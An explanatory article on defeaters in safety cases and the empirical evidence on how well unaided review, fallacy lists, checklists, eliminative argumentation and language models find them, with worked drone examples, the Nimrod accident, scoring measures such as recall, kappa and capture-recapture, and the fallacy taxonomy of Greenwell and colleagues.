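# How well different techniques find defeaters in safety cases: the empirical evidence

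## What is a defeater, and how do people look for one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Armed forces, railways, nuclear operators and other organisations whose failures can kill people use safety cases to justify putting a system into service and keeping it there. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure in the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance (ASEMS), ties the argument to "a given application in a given environment". A safety case for flying a small drone over open fields on a calm day therefore doesn't justify flying it among tall buildings in gusty wind, where it may be unsafe. An "assurance case" is the same kind of argument applied to any property, such as security.

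The organisation that builds, buys or operates the system usually writes the safety case, sometimes through hired consultants. On British defence projects, work begins at the concept stage, and the project team issues updated reports as the design matures, for instance before user trials and again before the equipment enters service. The project's own staff check the safety case, independent specialists examine it where necessary, and a regulator or certification authority may have to approve it. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body, also recommends self-review by colleagues who kept some distance from the writing, or by people who can imagine themselves as the person responsible for acceptance. Outside reviewers are more independent but, the standard notes, usually know less about the system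 than the author does.

Inside the document, claims and evidence form a tree. A claim is a statement, true or false, that the author wants the argument to establish. The top claim is broad, such as that the drone can safely complete its mission. The author splits it into narrower claims about things such as the battery, the radio link and the weather, and keeps splitting until each claim is supported directly by evidence, such as a test report, a design review or a log of past operation. The argument is the reasoning that connects one level to the next, and it can be very short. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, by the safety consultancy Adelard, gives the example "because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards".

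Two graphical notations are common. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), authors draw claims as "goals", lines of reasoning as "strategies" and references to evidence as "solutions", with side boxes for context and assumptions. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which Adelard developed, has claim, argument and evidence nodes, and authors may omit the argument node where the reasoning is obvious.

### The three kinds of defeater

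A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, a piece of evidence for it, or the step from that evidence to the claim. Test results and past flights make a claim more credible but don't prove it, so new information can always overturn the claim.

*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gives an example from a safety case for a small drone. The claim is that the drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission, and the defeater is that the battery monitor may be miscalibrated. The pilot knows the charge only through the monitor. If it shows 90% when the battery holds 60%, the reading doesn't support the claim, even though 60% may be enough.

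Suppose the author supports this claim with two facts: the monitor shows a nearly full battery before take-off, and the drone used little power in two one-minute test flights. Someone who doubts the monitor is doubting the evidence, and Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), call this kind of doubt an undermining defeater.

Even if both facts are true, two one-minute flights are weak grounds for a conclusion about an eight-minute mission, because they don't show how the battery behaves after longer use. The evidence is sound but the step from evidence to claim is weak, so this is an undercutting defeater. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) uses this inference as its example of a hasty generalisation.

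A rebutting defeater names a circumstance in which the claim itself is false. Gohar and colleagues give an example for the battery, in which the wind is stronger than anticipated and drains the charge quickly. A drone that flies into a headwind all the way home may run out of power regardless of what the monitor and the test flights showed.

If the wind really is that strong, the claim is false for that flight. But if the monitor is miscalibrated, the claim may still be true, because the monitor might read too low and the drone may have charge to spare. In that case the author has failed to show that the flight is safe, which is reason enough to withhold approval even though it doesn't prove that the flight is dangerous.

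The kinds of defeater are not always easy to tell apart. Goodenough and colleagues begin rebutting and undercutting defeaters with the word "Unless" and undermining ones with "But". Gohar and Lutz phrase the calibration doubt with "Unless" and attach it to the claim, although it works by discrediting a measurement. Strong wind could also be classed as an undercutting defeater, because it is a condition under which the step from "battery nearly full" to "mission completed" fails. Goodenough and colleagues class atypical conditions of use this way in a worked example about the keypad of a medical device. The SCSC contributors acknowledge in a footnote that they use "rebuttal" and "undercutting" differently in two parts of the same standard. Counts of how many defeaters of each kind a technique finds therefore depend partly on how someone drew the argument.

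*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) says that a defeater is to an argument what a hazard is to a system. A hazard is something about the drone or its surroundings that could cause harm, while a defeater is something wrong with the reasons for believing that the harm is under control. Searching for defeaters sometimes exposes a hazard that nobody had considered.

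A proposed defeater is only a suspicion until someone investigates it. If the investigation confirms it, the author has to change the safety case and perhaps the system as well. For the drone, that could mean calibrating the monitor before every mission or running a full-length test flight. The author can also narrow the claim, which might then cover only flights below a certain wind speed. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists narrowing the claim alongside repairing the system. Bloomfield and colleagues allow a small enough flaw to be openly accepted as a residual risk. If a defeater turns out to be a false alarm, they would keep it on file with its refutation for the next reviewer who has the same worry.

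### Why a missed defeater is dangerous

People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, and they tend to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers to guard against this confirmation bias by deliberately generating doubts. A missed defeater is not visible in the safety case. Every claim in the tree has something beneath it, so the diagram looks complete and a reader is more confident than the evidence warrants.

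The usual example is the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. BAE Systems had drawn it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser, according to findings from the official inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The inquiry found that the safety case had taken nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers, in passages quoted by the London Review of Books in *Normalisation of Deviance*. It blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

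That assumption has a simple undercutting defeater. Thirty years without a fatal fire do not show that fuel cannot reach a hot pipe, especially in an ageing aircraft with a history of fuel leaks. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, told nuclear engineers in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had ignited on just such a pipe, and that the design had carried the risk for decades. The operators and engineers at the home base, who knew the aircraft best, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

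The Nimrod failure was only partly a failure to think of something. About 40% of the risks in the safety case, including the fatal one, were not properly closed off or mitigated, so reviewers had visible gaps to question. The safety case still went through, at a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave saw a wider pattern in which people writing military safety cases argued that equipment was safe when they should have asked why it might not be, and auditors checked the process more than the substance. He also endorsed safety researcher Tim Kelly's complaint that safety cases need someone with the skill to challenge their assumptions, and that this skill is too often missing.

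### Five ways to search

Goodenough and colleagues concede that someone can always raise another doubt, and their method ends the search for defeaters when the people involved no longer find further doubts credible. The SCSC contributors count considering counter-evidence among the hardest parts of the work, because a reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field to notice what an argument leaves out. Much of the literature concerns what to do with a defeater after someone has found it. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, explain at length how to record and assess defeaters but leave the methods of finding them to a separate document. Gohar and colleagues report that some organisations search a safety case for defeaters once, while others return to it repeatedly and concentrate on the areas of greatest risk.

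The simplest technique is unaided review, in which an expert reads the safety case and notes whatever seems wrong, without a list, guide or tool. What they notice depends on what they know, so a pilot who has flown drones in winter may ask about cold batteries where a software engineer would not.

Reviewers can also check a safety case against a list of fallacies, which are recurring patterns of bad reasoning. Greenwell and colleagues published such a list for safety arguments in 2006. Gohar and colleagues illustrate its 18 entries with drone examples, such as the circular argument "The battery won't fail if the battery works correctly."

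A checklist is a fixed list of questions or faults that the reviewer works through, so that the review depends less on memory and mood. The review procedure in the GSN standard works much like one. The reviewer first checks that they understand the argument, then looks for unfinished parts, such as unsupported claims, then for missing explanations. Only then does the reviewer ask whether the argument is strong enough, for instance whether two pieces of evidence are independent. Gohar and colleagues also offer their classification of defeaters, which has seven broad categories, for use as a checklist.

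In eliminative argumentation, the author looks for defeaters while writing the safety case. For each claim, piece of evidence and inference, the author writes down the reasons for doubt and then tries to answer them one by one. Confidence grows as doubts are answered, and unanswered doubts stay visible in the document.

The newest of the five techniques is to ask a language model for defeaters. Gohar and Lutz told the model to act as an expert safety analyst, gave it one claim at a time and asked for all the unique defeaters it could find. Human analysts still have to decide which of its answers are valid.

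## How can one measure whether a technique finds defeaters?

Nobody knows how many defeaters a real safety case contains. A reviewer who finds 12 may have found nearly all of them or only a small share, and nothing in the document shows which. Before researchers can score a technique, they must decide what counts as a true defeater. They have four main ways to do this, and each skews the result. Much of the experience with these methods comes from reviews of scientific papers and software interfaces, where reviewers also search for flaws without knowing how many there are.

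### Four stand-ins for the true set of defeaters

An experimenter can seed an argument with flaws and count how many the reviewers find. In the drone's safety case, for example, the experimenter might delete the test report that supports the claim about the radio link. The score then depends on how well the experimenter hid the flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had language models and two commercial tools review them. The first set of errors was too easy to reveal differences between the systems, so Litvak made subtler ones, some by deleting key sentences. The best system then caught 71 and the worst 30. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions, which is discouraging for safety cases, where the flaw is often something the author left out.

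Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, deliberately varied the difficulty by planting subtle, clear and blatant errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Almost every system found more of the blatant ones. Planted flaws can also be easy to spot because they clash with the surrounding text. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters read 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers, and judged that 34% didn't fit the sentences around them. Still, some planted flaws are hard to find. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which medical journal reviewers received papers with nine major planted errors and found, on average, three or fewer. A more serious limit is that experimenters can only plant flaws they have thought of.

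A researcher can also take a safety case whose defeaters earlier analysts have written down and count how many of them a technique finds. These defeaters are doubts that people really raised, but the list includes only what those analysts thought of. A technique that finds the same kinds of defeaters as they did therefore scores well, and a valid defeater that they overlooked counts as a mistake. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), raise further objections to such tests of language models. The examples came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so a model might have repeated an answer from its training data. They were also small academic examples, far from a full safety argument. Some researchers had complained that a model didn't produce the "right number" of defeaters, and Graydon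 and Lehman ask what that number is supposed to be.

Someone also has to decide whether a proposed defeater matches a known one. If the list of known defeaters contains "the battery monitor may be miscalibrated" and the technique proposes "the voltage sensor may drift in the cold", the proposal could be a match or a new defeater. In one test that Graydon and Lehman describe, assessors could call an answer a complete match, a partial match or no match, and the score depends on how one counts the partial matches.

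The system's own engineers can settle many doubts that an outsider can't. They may know, for example, that a technician calibrates the battery monitor before every flight. Viger, Murphy and colleagues generated 171 defeaters with a language model for two industrial safety cases, and the developers of those cases confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or errors. In the talk *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) reported that about 52% of the same defeaters met a looser standard, which was to give concrete information on what was wrong, where and why.

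However, engineers have a stake in their own argument and may share its blind spots, so they can dismiss a sound objection. Asking them about the defeaters a technique proposed also doesn't reveal which ones it missed. Outside reviewers may get few answers to their questions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review, taking about four person-months, of a safety case for one of Google DeepMind's AI models. The reviewers' only contact with the company was some clarification of the top claim beforehand and a chance for the company to comment on a late draft.

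Finally, one can wait to see whether a failure confirms a defeater. The fire on the Nimrod showed that the doubt about fuel and hot pipes was real. With scientific papers, the equivalent is a correction or retraction, and *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tests language models on 91 such errors in 83 papers. These errors occurred naturally, so the experimenter can't have made them too easy. But most defeaters never cause a visible failure, and even the Nimrod doubt would have counted as a false alarm if someone had scored it against the accident record in 2005, before the fire.

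Graydon and Holloway discuss the same problem for software safety standards in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*. Accidents may be too rare for reliable statistics, companies are reluctant to release their records, and organisations may log defects differently. A good safety record may also be due to careful developers who would have done well with any technique.

Some researchers combine two of these methods because neither gives a complete measure on its own. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), human researchers checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI tool had reported in 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83%). To estimate how many mistakes the tool had missed, the researchers also planted 90 mistakes, and the tool found 60% of them.

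### Recall, precision, unique finds and cost

Recall is the share of defeaters on the reference list that a technique finds. Precision is the share of the defeaters it proposes that are valid. Suppose the reference list contains 20 defeaters that earlier analysts recorded in the drone's safety case. A technique proposes 50 defeaters, and 12 of them match different entries on the list. Recall is 12/20, or 60%. If only matches count as valid, precision is 12/50, or 24%.

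Suppose judges then read the other 38 proposals and consider 8 of them reasonable. Precision rises to 20/50, or 40%, although the technique's output hasn't changed. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether new defeaters could count as correct.

The 8 new defeaters also show that the reference list was incomplete. The analysts and the technique together found 28 valid defeaters. Each found 20 (about 71%), including 8 that the other missed. There may be more that both missed, and the overlap between two reviewers can be used to estimate roughly how many.

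Unique finds matter when an organisation can use more than one technique. Refine.ink, one of the commercial tools in Litvak's test, found 57 errors, and five other systems found more. But Refine.ink found more of the errors that the best system missed than any other tool or model did. All the systems together found 93 errors.

A technique can raise its recall by proposing more defeaters. The systems that caught more of the planted errors in Litvak's study generally made more comments, and one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 66 errors with 704 comments. Litvak couldn't calculate precision because the original papers had flaws of their own and nobody had checked the remaining comments. Zubeldia and colleagues dealt with this by also giving each system unaltered papers and assessing its objections. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false.

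Effort per valid defeater is the total effort, including the time people spend weeding out bad proposals, divided by the number of valid defeaters. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each of the 50 proposals in the example, checking takes 500 minutes, which is 25 minutes for each of the 20 valid defeaters and more than an hour for each of the 8 new ones. Litvak's prices were about four cents per caught error for GPT-5.5 and $8.77 for Refine.ink, and neither includes the time people spend reading the comments.

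### When severity changes the ranking

A plain count gives a vague label in the diagram the same weight as a miscalibrated battery monitor. Suppose technique A finds ten minor defeaters and one major one, while technique B finds four minor and three major. A scores higher on a plain count, 11 to 7. If a major defeater counts as much as ten minor ones, B scores higher, 34 to 20. B ranks first whenever a major defeater is worth more than three minor ones, so the researcher should fix the weights before seeing the results. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater that includes its severity or potential impact, which could be used to set the weights.

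*User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) compared four ways to find problems in a software interface. Specialists reviewed the interface, researchers watched ordinary users try it, and two teams of software engineers each used a structured method. One team used a set of 62 guidelines. The other did a "cognitive walkthrough", going through typical tasks step by step and comparing what the software does with what a user would expect. Seven raters then scored each problem from 1 (trivial) to 9 (critical).

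| Technique | Problems found | Problems in the most severe third | Severity points per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist review | 105 | 28 | 12 |
| User testing | 31 | 18 | 1 |
| Guidelines | 35 | 12 | 2 |
| Cognitive walkthrough | 35 | 9 | 3 |

Specialist review did best on every measure, but the ranking of the other three techniques varied by measure. User testing found the fewest problems overall but the second-highest number of severe ones, and it ranked last when results were adjusted for the hours spent.

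### Do the judges agree, and are they right?

Most of these scores rest on somebody's opinion that a defeater is valid or severe, so researchers often have two people judge the same defeaters and report how far they agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who tossed coins would also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

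Suppose two judges each accept half of the defeaters. By chance, they would both accept a quarter and both reject a quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 is full agreement, 0 is chance agreement, and a negative value is less agreement than chance would produce.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated kappa for two experts who had rated the defeaters of Viger and colleagues. One of the two safety cases was for a car's adaptive cruise control. The experts scored the reason given for each of 75 defeaters from 0 (absent) to 2 (specific and reasonable), and agreed on 42 (56%). But both had given most defeaters a 2, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, and kappa was −0.024.

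Kappa can be low even when judges agree often, if they give nearly everything the same score. If two judges each accept 90% of the defeaters, chance agreement is 82%, and an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of about −0.11. The same observed agreement gives 0.6 when chance agreement is 50%. It helps to see the raw agreement and the spread of scores alongside kappa.

A high kappa doesn't show that either judge is right. Two engineers who trust the battery monitor will both reject the doubt about its calibration, so they will agree perfectly even if the monitor is wrong. The mistaken belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" was also widely shared. Automated judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. Zubeldia and colleagues used three language models to decide which planted errors a review had caught, and the three were unanimous in 93.5% of cases. The researchers compared those verdicts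 with a human's on only one of their 30 papers.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of two techniques has to use the same argument for both. GPT-5.5, given the same detailed instructions, found 61% of the planted errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers and 81% in their machine-learning papers. If they had tried a different technique on each set, a gap of 20 points could have come from the papers alone. But a reviewer who has already searched an argument remembers its flaws, so different people have to use each technique. The experimenter has to make sure that the groups are comparable, ideally by assigning people to them at random.

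Jeffries and colleagues tested every technique on the same interface, but with different kinds of people. Their specialists had advanced degrees and years of practice in evaluating interfaces, while software engineers used the guidelines and the walkthrough. Two of the three engineers with the guidelines already had 20 and 40 hours of experience with the product, and about a third of the problems that team found came from this experience and not from the guidelines. Some of the difference between techniques was therefore due to the people using them. The choice of baseline also matters, and Graydon and Lehman argue that a language model should be compared with realistic alternatives, such as engineers working with a checklist of defeaters, and not only with engineers who have no help.

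Reviewers also need equal time, because a technique may find more only because someone looked for longer. That time includes learning the technique and, for a language model, checking its output. In the interface study, user testing took 199 person-hours of analysis and the specialist review took 20.

The judges shouldn't know which technique produced which defeater. Jeffries and colleagues had everyone report problems on the same form, but the reports from user testing contained phrases such as "users had trouble", which revealed their source. The raters scored those problems as more severe on average, and the researchers suspected that bias was part of the reason. Someone outside the judging panel should therefore rewrite the defeaters in a uniform style and shuffle them before the judges see them.

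## How much do unaided reviewers find, and do they find the same things?

In interviews published in 2024, 19 practitioners described how they gain confidence in an assurance case. The most common methods were review (often by peers), raising defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. Twelve of the 19 (63%) described using defeaters. The practitioners preferred qualitative methods to numerical ones, and the obstacles they named included extra work, poor guidance and results that depend on who interprets them. The interviews did not measure how many defeaters practitioners catch or miss.

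Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) say in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They warn that reviewers who have to find the argument in so much text may end up checking its presentation and hardly examine the reasoning. The studies that count what reviewers find used much shorter material, so their reviewers had an easier job in that respect.

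### Two reviewers, three safety cases

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two of their team read three real safety cases for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, to learn how common fallacies are in such arguments and which kinds occur. The paper's list of fallacies came out of this work. The two reviewers worked separately and without a list, though both knew the basics of fallacious reasoning from the philosophical literature. Each highlighted any reasoning that looked faulty and wrote a short note saying why. They then pooled their notes and agreed on which ones described real fallacies.

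The team found eight publicly available safety cases and picked three that a non-specialist could follow. One supported a plan to let aircraft in European airspace fly with less vertical distance between them. Another was a preliminary study for managing all of that airspace as one system. The third concerned a store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. For the two aviation cases, the reviewers read only the main GSN diagrams, which filled nine and two pages. The waste case was 22 pages of bulleted text.

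Each cell below gives the number of fallacies that reviewer A found, the number that reviewer B found and the number of distinct fallacies.

| Type of fallacy | Reduced separation | Whole airspace | Waste repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 5 / 15 / 16 | – | – |
| Fallacious use of language | 2 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 6 / 6 | – |
| Red herring | 1 / 0 / 1 | 4 / 0 / 4 | – |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 / 0 / 4 | – | – |
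| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 / 0 / 3 | – | – |
| Fallacy of composition | – | 2 / 2 / 2 | – |
| Omission of key evidence | 0 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 / 2 |
| Arguing from ignorance | – | – | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| **Total** | **15 / 18 / 29** | **10 / 8 / 14** | **3 / 0 / 2** |

The "arguing from ignorance" row shows zero because A reported one such fallacy, but the two reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was sound. Without it, they found 45 distinct fallacies in the three cases, and only 8 (18%) were found by both. A found 27 and B found 26, each about 60% of the combined list. If all 45 are valid, each reviewer's recall was at most about 60%, and it was lower if there were fallacies that both missed.

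"Using the wrong reasons" means supporting a claim with statements that have no bearing on it. For example, the separation case included a claim that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training was validly designed. Four statements were offered in support, but only one was about whether the design was valid. The other three were about parts of the training programme having been specified.

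Fifteen of the 16 fallacies of this type were one faulty inference that the argument repeated. B flagged it every time, while A flagged the first few instances and chose to ignore the rest, which accounts for most of the difference in that row. If the repeated inference counts as one flaw, A found 24 flaws in the three cases and B found 12, so the two reviewers differed much more than their totals suggest.

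Greenwell and colleagues give two other explanations for the disagreement. The reviewers apparently had trouble agreeing on what counts as ambiguous, since each flagged two passages in the separation case as ambiguous or misleading, with no overlap. A also found more types of fallacy, possibly because A had more training and experience in logic and argumentation. Across the three cases, A reported nine red herrings or hasty generalisations and B reported none.

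The reviewers did agree completely on the fallacy of composition, inferring that a whole system is safe because its parts are. Both noticed that neither of the two arguments in the whole-airspace study considered what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to another in a neighbouring region. But each of the five omissions of key evidence was found by only one of them. In the waste case, A objected to the unsupported claim that the treatment of uncertainty was conservative. B found nothing wrong with that case, and both thought it the most convincing of the three.

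These counts are a limited measure of unaided review. The team used two reviewers to get a fuller list of fallacies, not to test whether they agreed. The reviewers judged whether their own finds were valid, and no engineer from the projects checked them. The reviewers also examined only the form of the arguments, so the study doesn't measure how often reviewers think of doubts that require knowledge of the equipment, such as "the battery monitor may be miscalibrated".

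### Fourteen safety cases for a kettle

A Japanese experiment found even less agreement. Yamamoto, Morisaki and Atsumi (2017), in *A Practical Approach to develop assurance case*, asked 14 graduate students each to write an assurance case arguing that an electric kettle heats water safely. Two graduate students with experience of assurance cases then reviewed all 14 cases. They first read each case directly, then reviewed it again by redrawing it as a diagram of things and the relations between them.

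In the direct review, the two students reported 78 distinct problems, 10 of which (13%) appeared in both students' reviews. Yamamoto and colleagues give the agreement as 22.7% because they divide those 10 by the average of 44 problems per student. By the same measure, agreement between the reviewers in Greenwell and colleagues' study was 30%.

Nearly all the disagreement was about wording. The students reported 63 unclear passages and had none in common. They also reported 15 places where they couldn't trace what a statement was based on, and had 10 of those in common. Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers also rarely agreed on language problems, sharing only 2 of the 10 they found. A missing link is easier to point to than an ambiguous phrase. Whether a phrase is ambiguous depends on what the reader already knows, so two careful readers can disagree.

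In the direct review, neither student reported anything missing from any of the 14 cases. When they reviewed the same cases again with the diagrams, they reported 25 missing items, and both students found 15 of these. They also reported that many of the cases listed risks without any countermeasures. Their earlier agreement that nothing was missing was therefore not evidence that the cases were complete. We can't tell how much the diagrams themselves helped, because the students already knew the cases by the second review. Nobody else checked whether the problems reported in either review were real.

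### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Estimates based on the overlap between two reviewers usually use capture-recapture, a method for counting animals. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

With reviewers, A's finds are the marked fish and B's are the second catch. In the whole-airspace case, A found 10 fallacies and B found 4 of those 10, so B seems to catch about 40% of what is there. B found 8 in total, and 8 is 40% of 20. The general formula is:

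estimated total = (finds of A × finds of B) / finds they share

The reviewers found 14 distinct fallacies in that case, so an estimate of 20 suggests that both missed about 6. In the separation case, A found 15, B found 18 and they shared 4, which gives an estimate of 15 × 18 / 4 = 67.5. The pair found 29 distinct fallacies, so by this estimate they missed more than 38. Both estimates are fragile, and they are new calculations from the counts of Greenwell and colleagues, who made no such estimates themselves.

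All four shared fallacies in the separation case were instances of a single inference repeated in the argument. The estimate therefore depends on when A stopped flagging it. The next table gives the total under different ways of counting that inference.

| How the repeated inference counts | A | B | Shared | Distinct | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each time a reviewer flagged it | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 | 67.5 |
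| As if A had flagged every repeat too | 26 | 18 | 15 | 29 | 31.2 |
| Once, however often it recurs | 12 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 48 |
| Not at all, nor any other "wrong reasons" | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 | none |

The first two rows cover the same argument and the same 29 known fallacies. If reviewer A had kept flagging the repeats, the estimated total would have fallen from 67.5 to 31.2, and the pair would appear to have missed about two fallacies instead of 38. Without that type of fallacy, the two reviewers found no fallacies in common, so the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

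Chapman's variant avoids the division by zero by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end. For the last row it gives 11 × 4 / 1 − 1 = 43. But with no shared finds, we can infer very little from this number about how many flaws remain.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, tested several versions of the method on simulated inspections of software documents with 30 defects each. They ran 1,000 inspections for each combination of inspector skill and defect difficulty. In one set, where each inspector had a 45% chance of finding any given defect, the simple formula's median estimate was only about 3% too low.

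In another set, the inspectors had the same 45% chance of finding each of 10 easy defects but only a 5% chance of finding each of the other 20. The median estimate was 60% too low, at about 12 defects instead of 30, because the inspectors kept finding the same easy defects and this overlap made it look as if few others were left. When all 30 defects were hard, the formula gave no estimate in 924 of the 1,000 inspections. Chapman's version always gave one, but its median was 85% too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also concluded that software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions and that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults.

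Differences in what safety-case reviewers look for could also bias the estimate upwards. If one looks mainly for red herrings and the other mainly for unsupported claims, they will have few findings in common even when each is thorough in their own area, and the formula will give too high a total. Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers did differ in the types of problem they reported, so it isn't clear whether the estimate of 67.5 is too high or too low.

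El-Emam and Laitenberger still think the method is useful, because an organisation may only need to decide whether to inspect a document again. A rough estimate is enough for that if it falls on the right side of a threshold. One threshold they used was 57%, the average share of defects that code inspections had found in earlier research. They found that Chapman's version led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

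In the separation case, even the decision whether to look again or stop depends on how A handled the repeats. With an estimate of 67.5 fallacies, the reviewers had found 43% and should look again, but with an estimate of 31.2 they had found 93% and could stop. Reviewers who use the method on a safety case should at least agree beforehand on how to count a recurring flaw.

Two reviewers also have to describe what they find clearly enough for someone to match their findings. Caseley, Guerra and Froome ran into this problem in *Measuring Hazard Identification* (2006), when they applied the same formula to hazard lists from two contractors competing to supply one piece of equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Each contractor had drawn up its own list from the same user requirements. Both teams were professionals and had spent almost the same number of hours on closely related safety work.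 Their task was different from reviewing a safety case, though, and they used checklists and a structured method to find hazards.

Halfway through the assessment, one contractor had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, excluding some optional features that the project later dropped. They shared 22 of 56 distinct hazards (39%). By the end, they had listed 40 and 41 and shared 35 of 46 (76%), and the estimated total number of hazards was just under 47. Some of the gaps were surprisingly basic, with one contractor omitting excessive vibration and the other omitting inadequate ventilation. Some of the differences arose because the two designs didn't have all the same hazards.

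Matching was easy when both lists named the same malfunction in slightly different words. It was harder when one contractor wrote "human error" and the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. An auditor could count that as one shared hazard, three or none. Agreement rose in the second comparison, and Caseley and colleagues think the contractors' lists had probably matured by then. But a different auditor did the matching that time, so some of the rise may have come from the auditor's judgement.

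## Does a list of fallacies help reviewers?

Two reviewers who work from the same list of fallacies look for the same things and call them by the same names, so they might disagree less than the pair who shared only 18% of their finds. There seems to be no published experiment that compares reviewers of safety cases with and without a list, so we don't know whether a list also helps them find more. In the nearest evidence, experiments on everyday arguments and political messages, training made people better at recognising bad arguments and messages, but in one large experiment it also made them worse at recognising harmless ones.

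### The 33 fallacies

Greenwell and colleagues started from five general catalogues of fallacies, with 339 entries in total. They removed entries they didn't expect to find in safety arguments and merged near-duplicates, which left 33 fallacies in eight categories. The drone examples in this table are invented.

| Category | Number of fallacies | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 2 | The claim reappears as its own support | "The battery is reliable because it doesn't fail" |
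| Diversionary arguments | 2 | Irrelevant material hides a weak claim | Ten pages about the camera in an argument about the battery |
| Fallacious appeals | 6 | The argument relies on an irrelevant authority, concept or comparison | "Most drone operators use this battery" |
| Mathematical fallacies | 5 | The author misuses probability or statistics | "No failures in two flights, so the failure rate is 0.00%" |
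| Unsupported assertions | 3 | The claim has no evidence | "The new radio is as good as the old one" |
| Anecdotal arguments | 5 | The claim holds in some circumstances, but perhaps not in general | "The drone once landed safely in rain, so rain is no problem" |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | An otherwise complete argument lacks something it needs | The battery and motor passed separate tests, but nobody tested them together |
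| Linguistic fallacies | 5 | The wording is vague or misleading | "The drone can fly in normal wind" |

Greenwell and colleagues first tried sorting the fallacies by whether the reasons given were irrelevant, unacceptable or insufficient. They gave this up because reviewers would have needed to know what was wrong with an argument before they could find the right category. The eight categories mostly follow the kind of argument instead, so a reviewer who comes across test statistics can turn to the mathematical fallacies without learning all 33. Gohar and colleagues use the older three-way division for the 18 fallacies in their classification of defeaters.

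A reviewer might first check whether the argument is circular, and then whether each reason is relevant to its claim. Next, the reviewer would check any appeals to standards or authorities, and any statistics. For unsupported or anecdotal claims, the reviewer would try to think of circumstances in which they would be false. If the argument follows a standard pattern, the reviewer would check that it includes all the evidence the pattern needs. Finally, the reviewer would look for words whose meaning changes from one part of the argument to another.

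Each entry has a definition and examples from safety work. "Arguing from ignorance", for instance, means supporting a claim by citing a lack of evidence against it. Suppose the drone's safety case contains this argument:

> Nobody has reported radio interference at the site. Interference is therefore no threat to the control link.

The only support for the claim is that there are no reports of interference, and the author doesn't mention that anyone looked for it. The argument is therefore fallacious, although the claim may still be true. If the author adds that an engineer scanned the relevant frequencies at the site for a week and found nothing, the argument may now be sound, because the entry makes an exception for a sufficiently exhaustive search. But a week is too short if a nearby radar station transmits only once a month, and a reviewer needs to know about radar to think of that.

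Some philosophers think this is a general problem with fallacies, because strict definitions fit few real arguments and looser ones fit good arguments as well as bad ones. Reviewer A flagged only one passage as arguing from ignorance, and that passage turned out to be sound.

### What the list leaves out

Greenwell and colleagues assumed that safety arguments contain no emotional appeals or deliberate deception, so they left out both kinds of fallacy. They also left out formal fallacies, which are errors in deductive logic, because authors can write deductive arguments in a formal language and have a computer check them. They dropped most causal fallacies, reasoning that safety arguments rarely try to show that one event caused another, but kept the mistake of inferring a cause from a correlation. Three safety cases are too few to confirm these assumptions.

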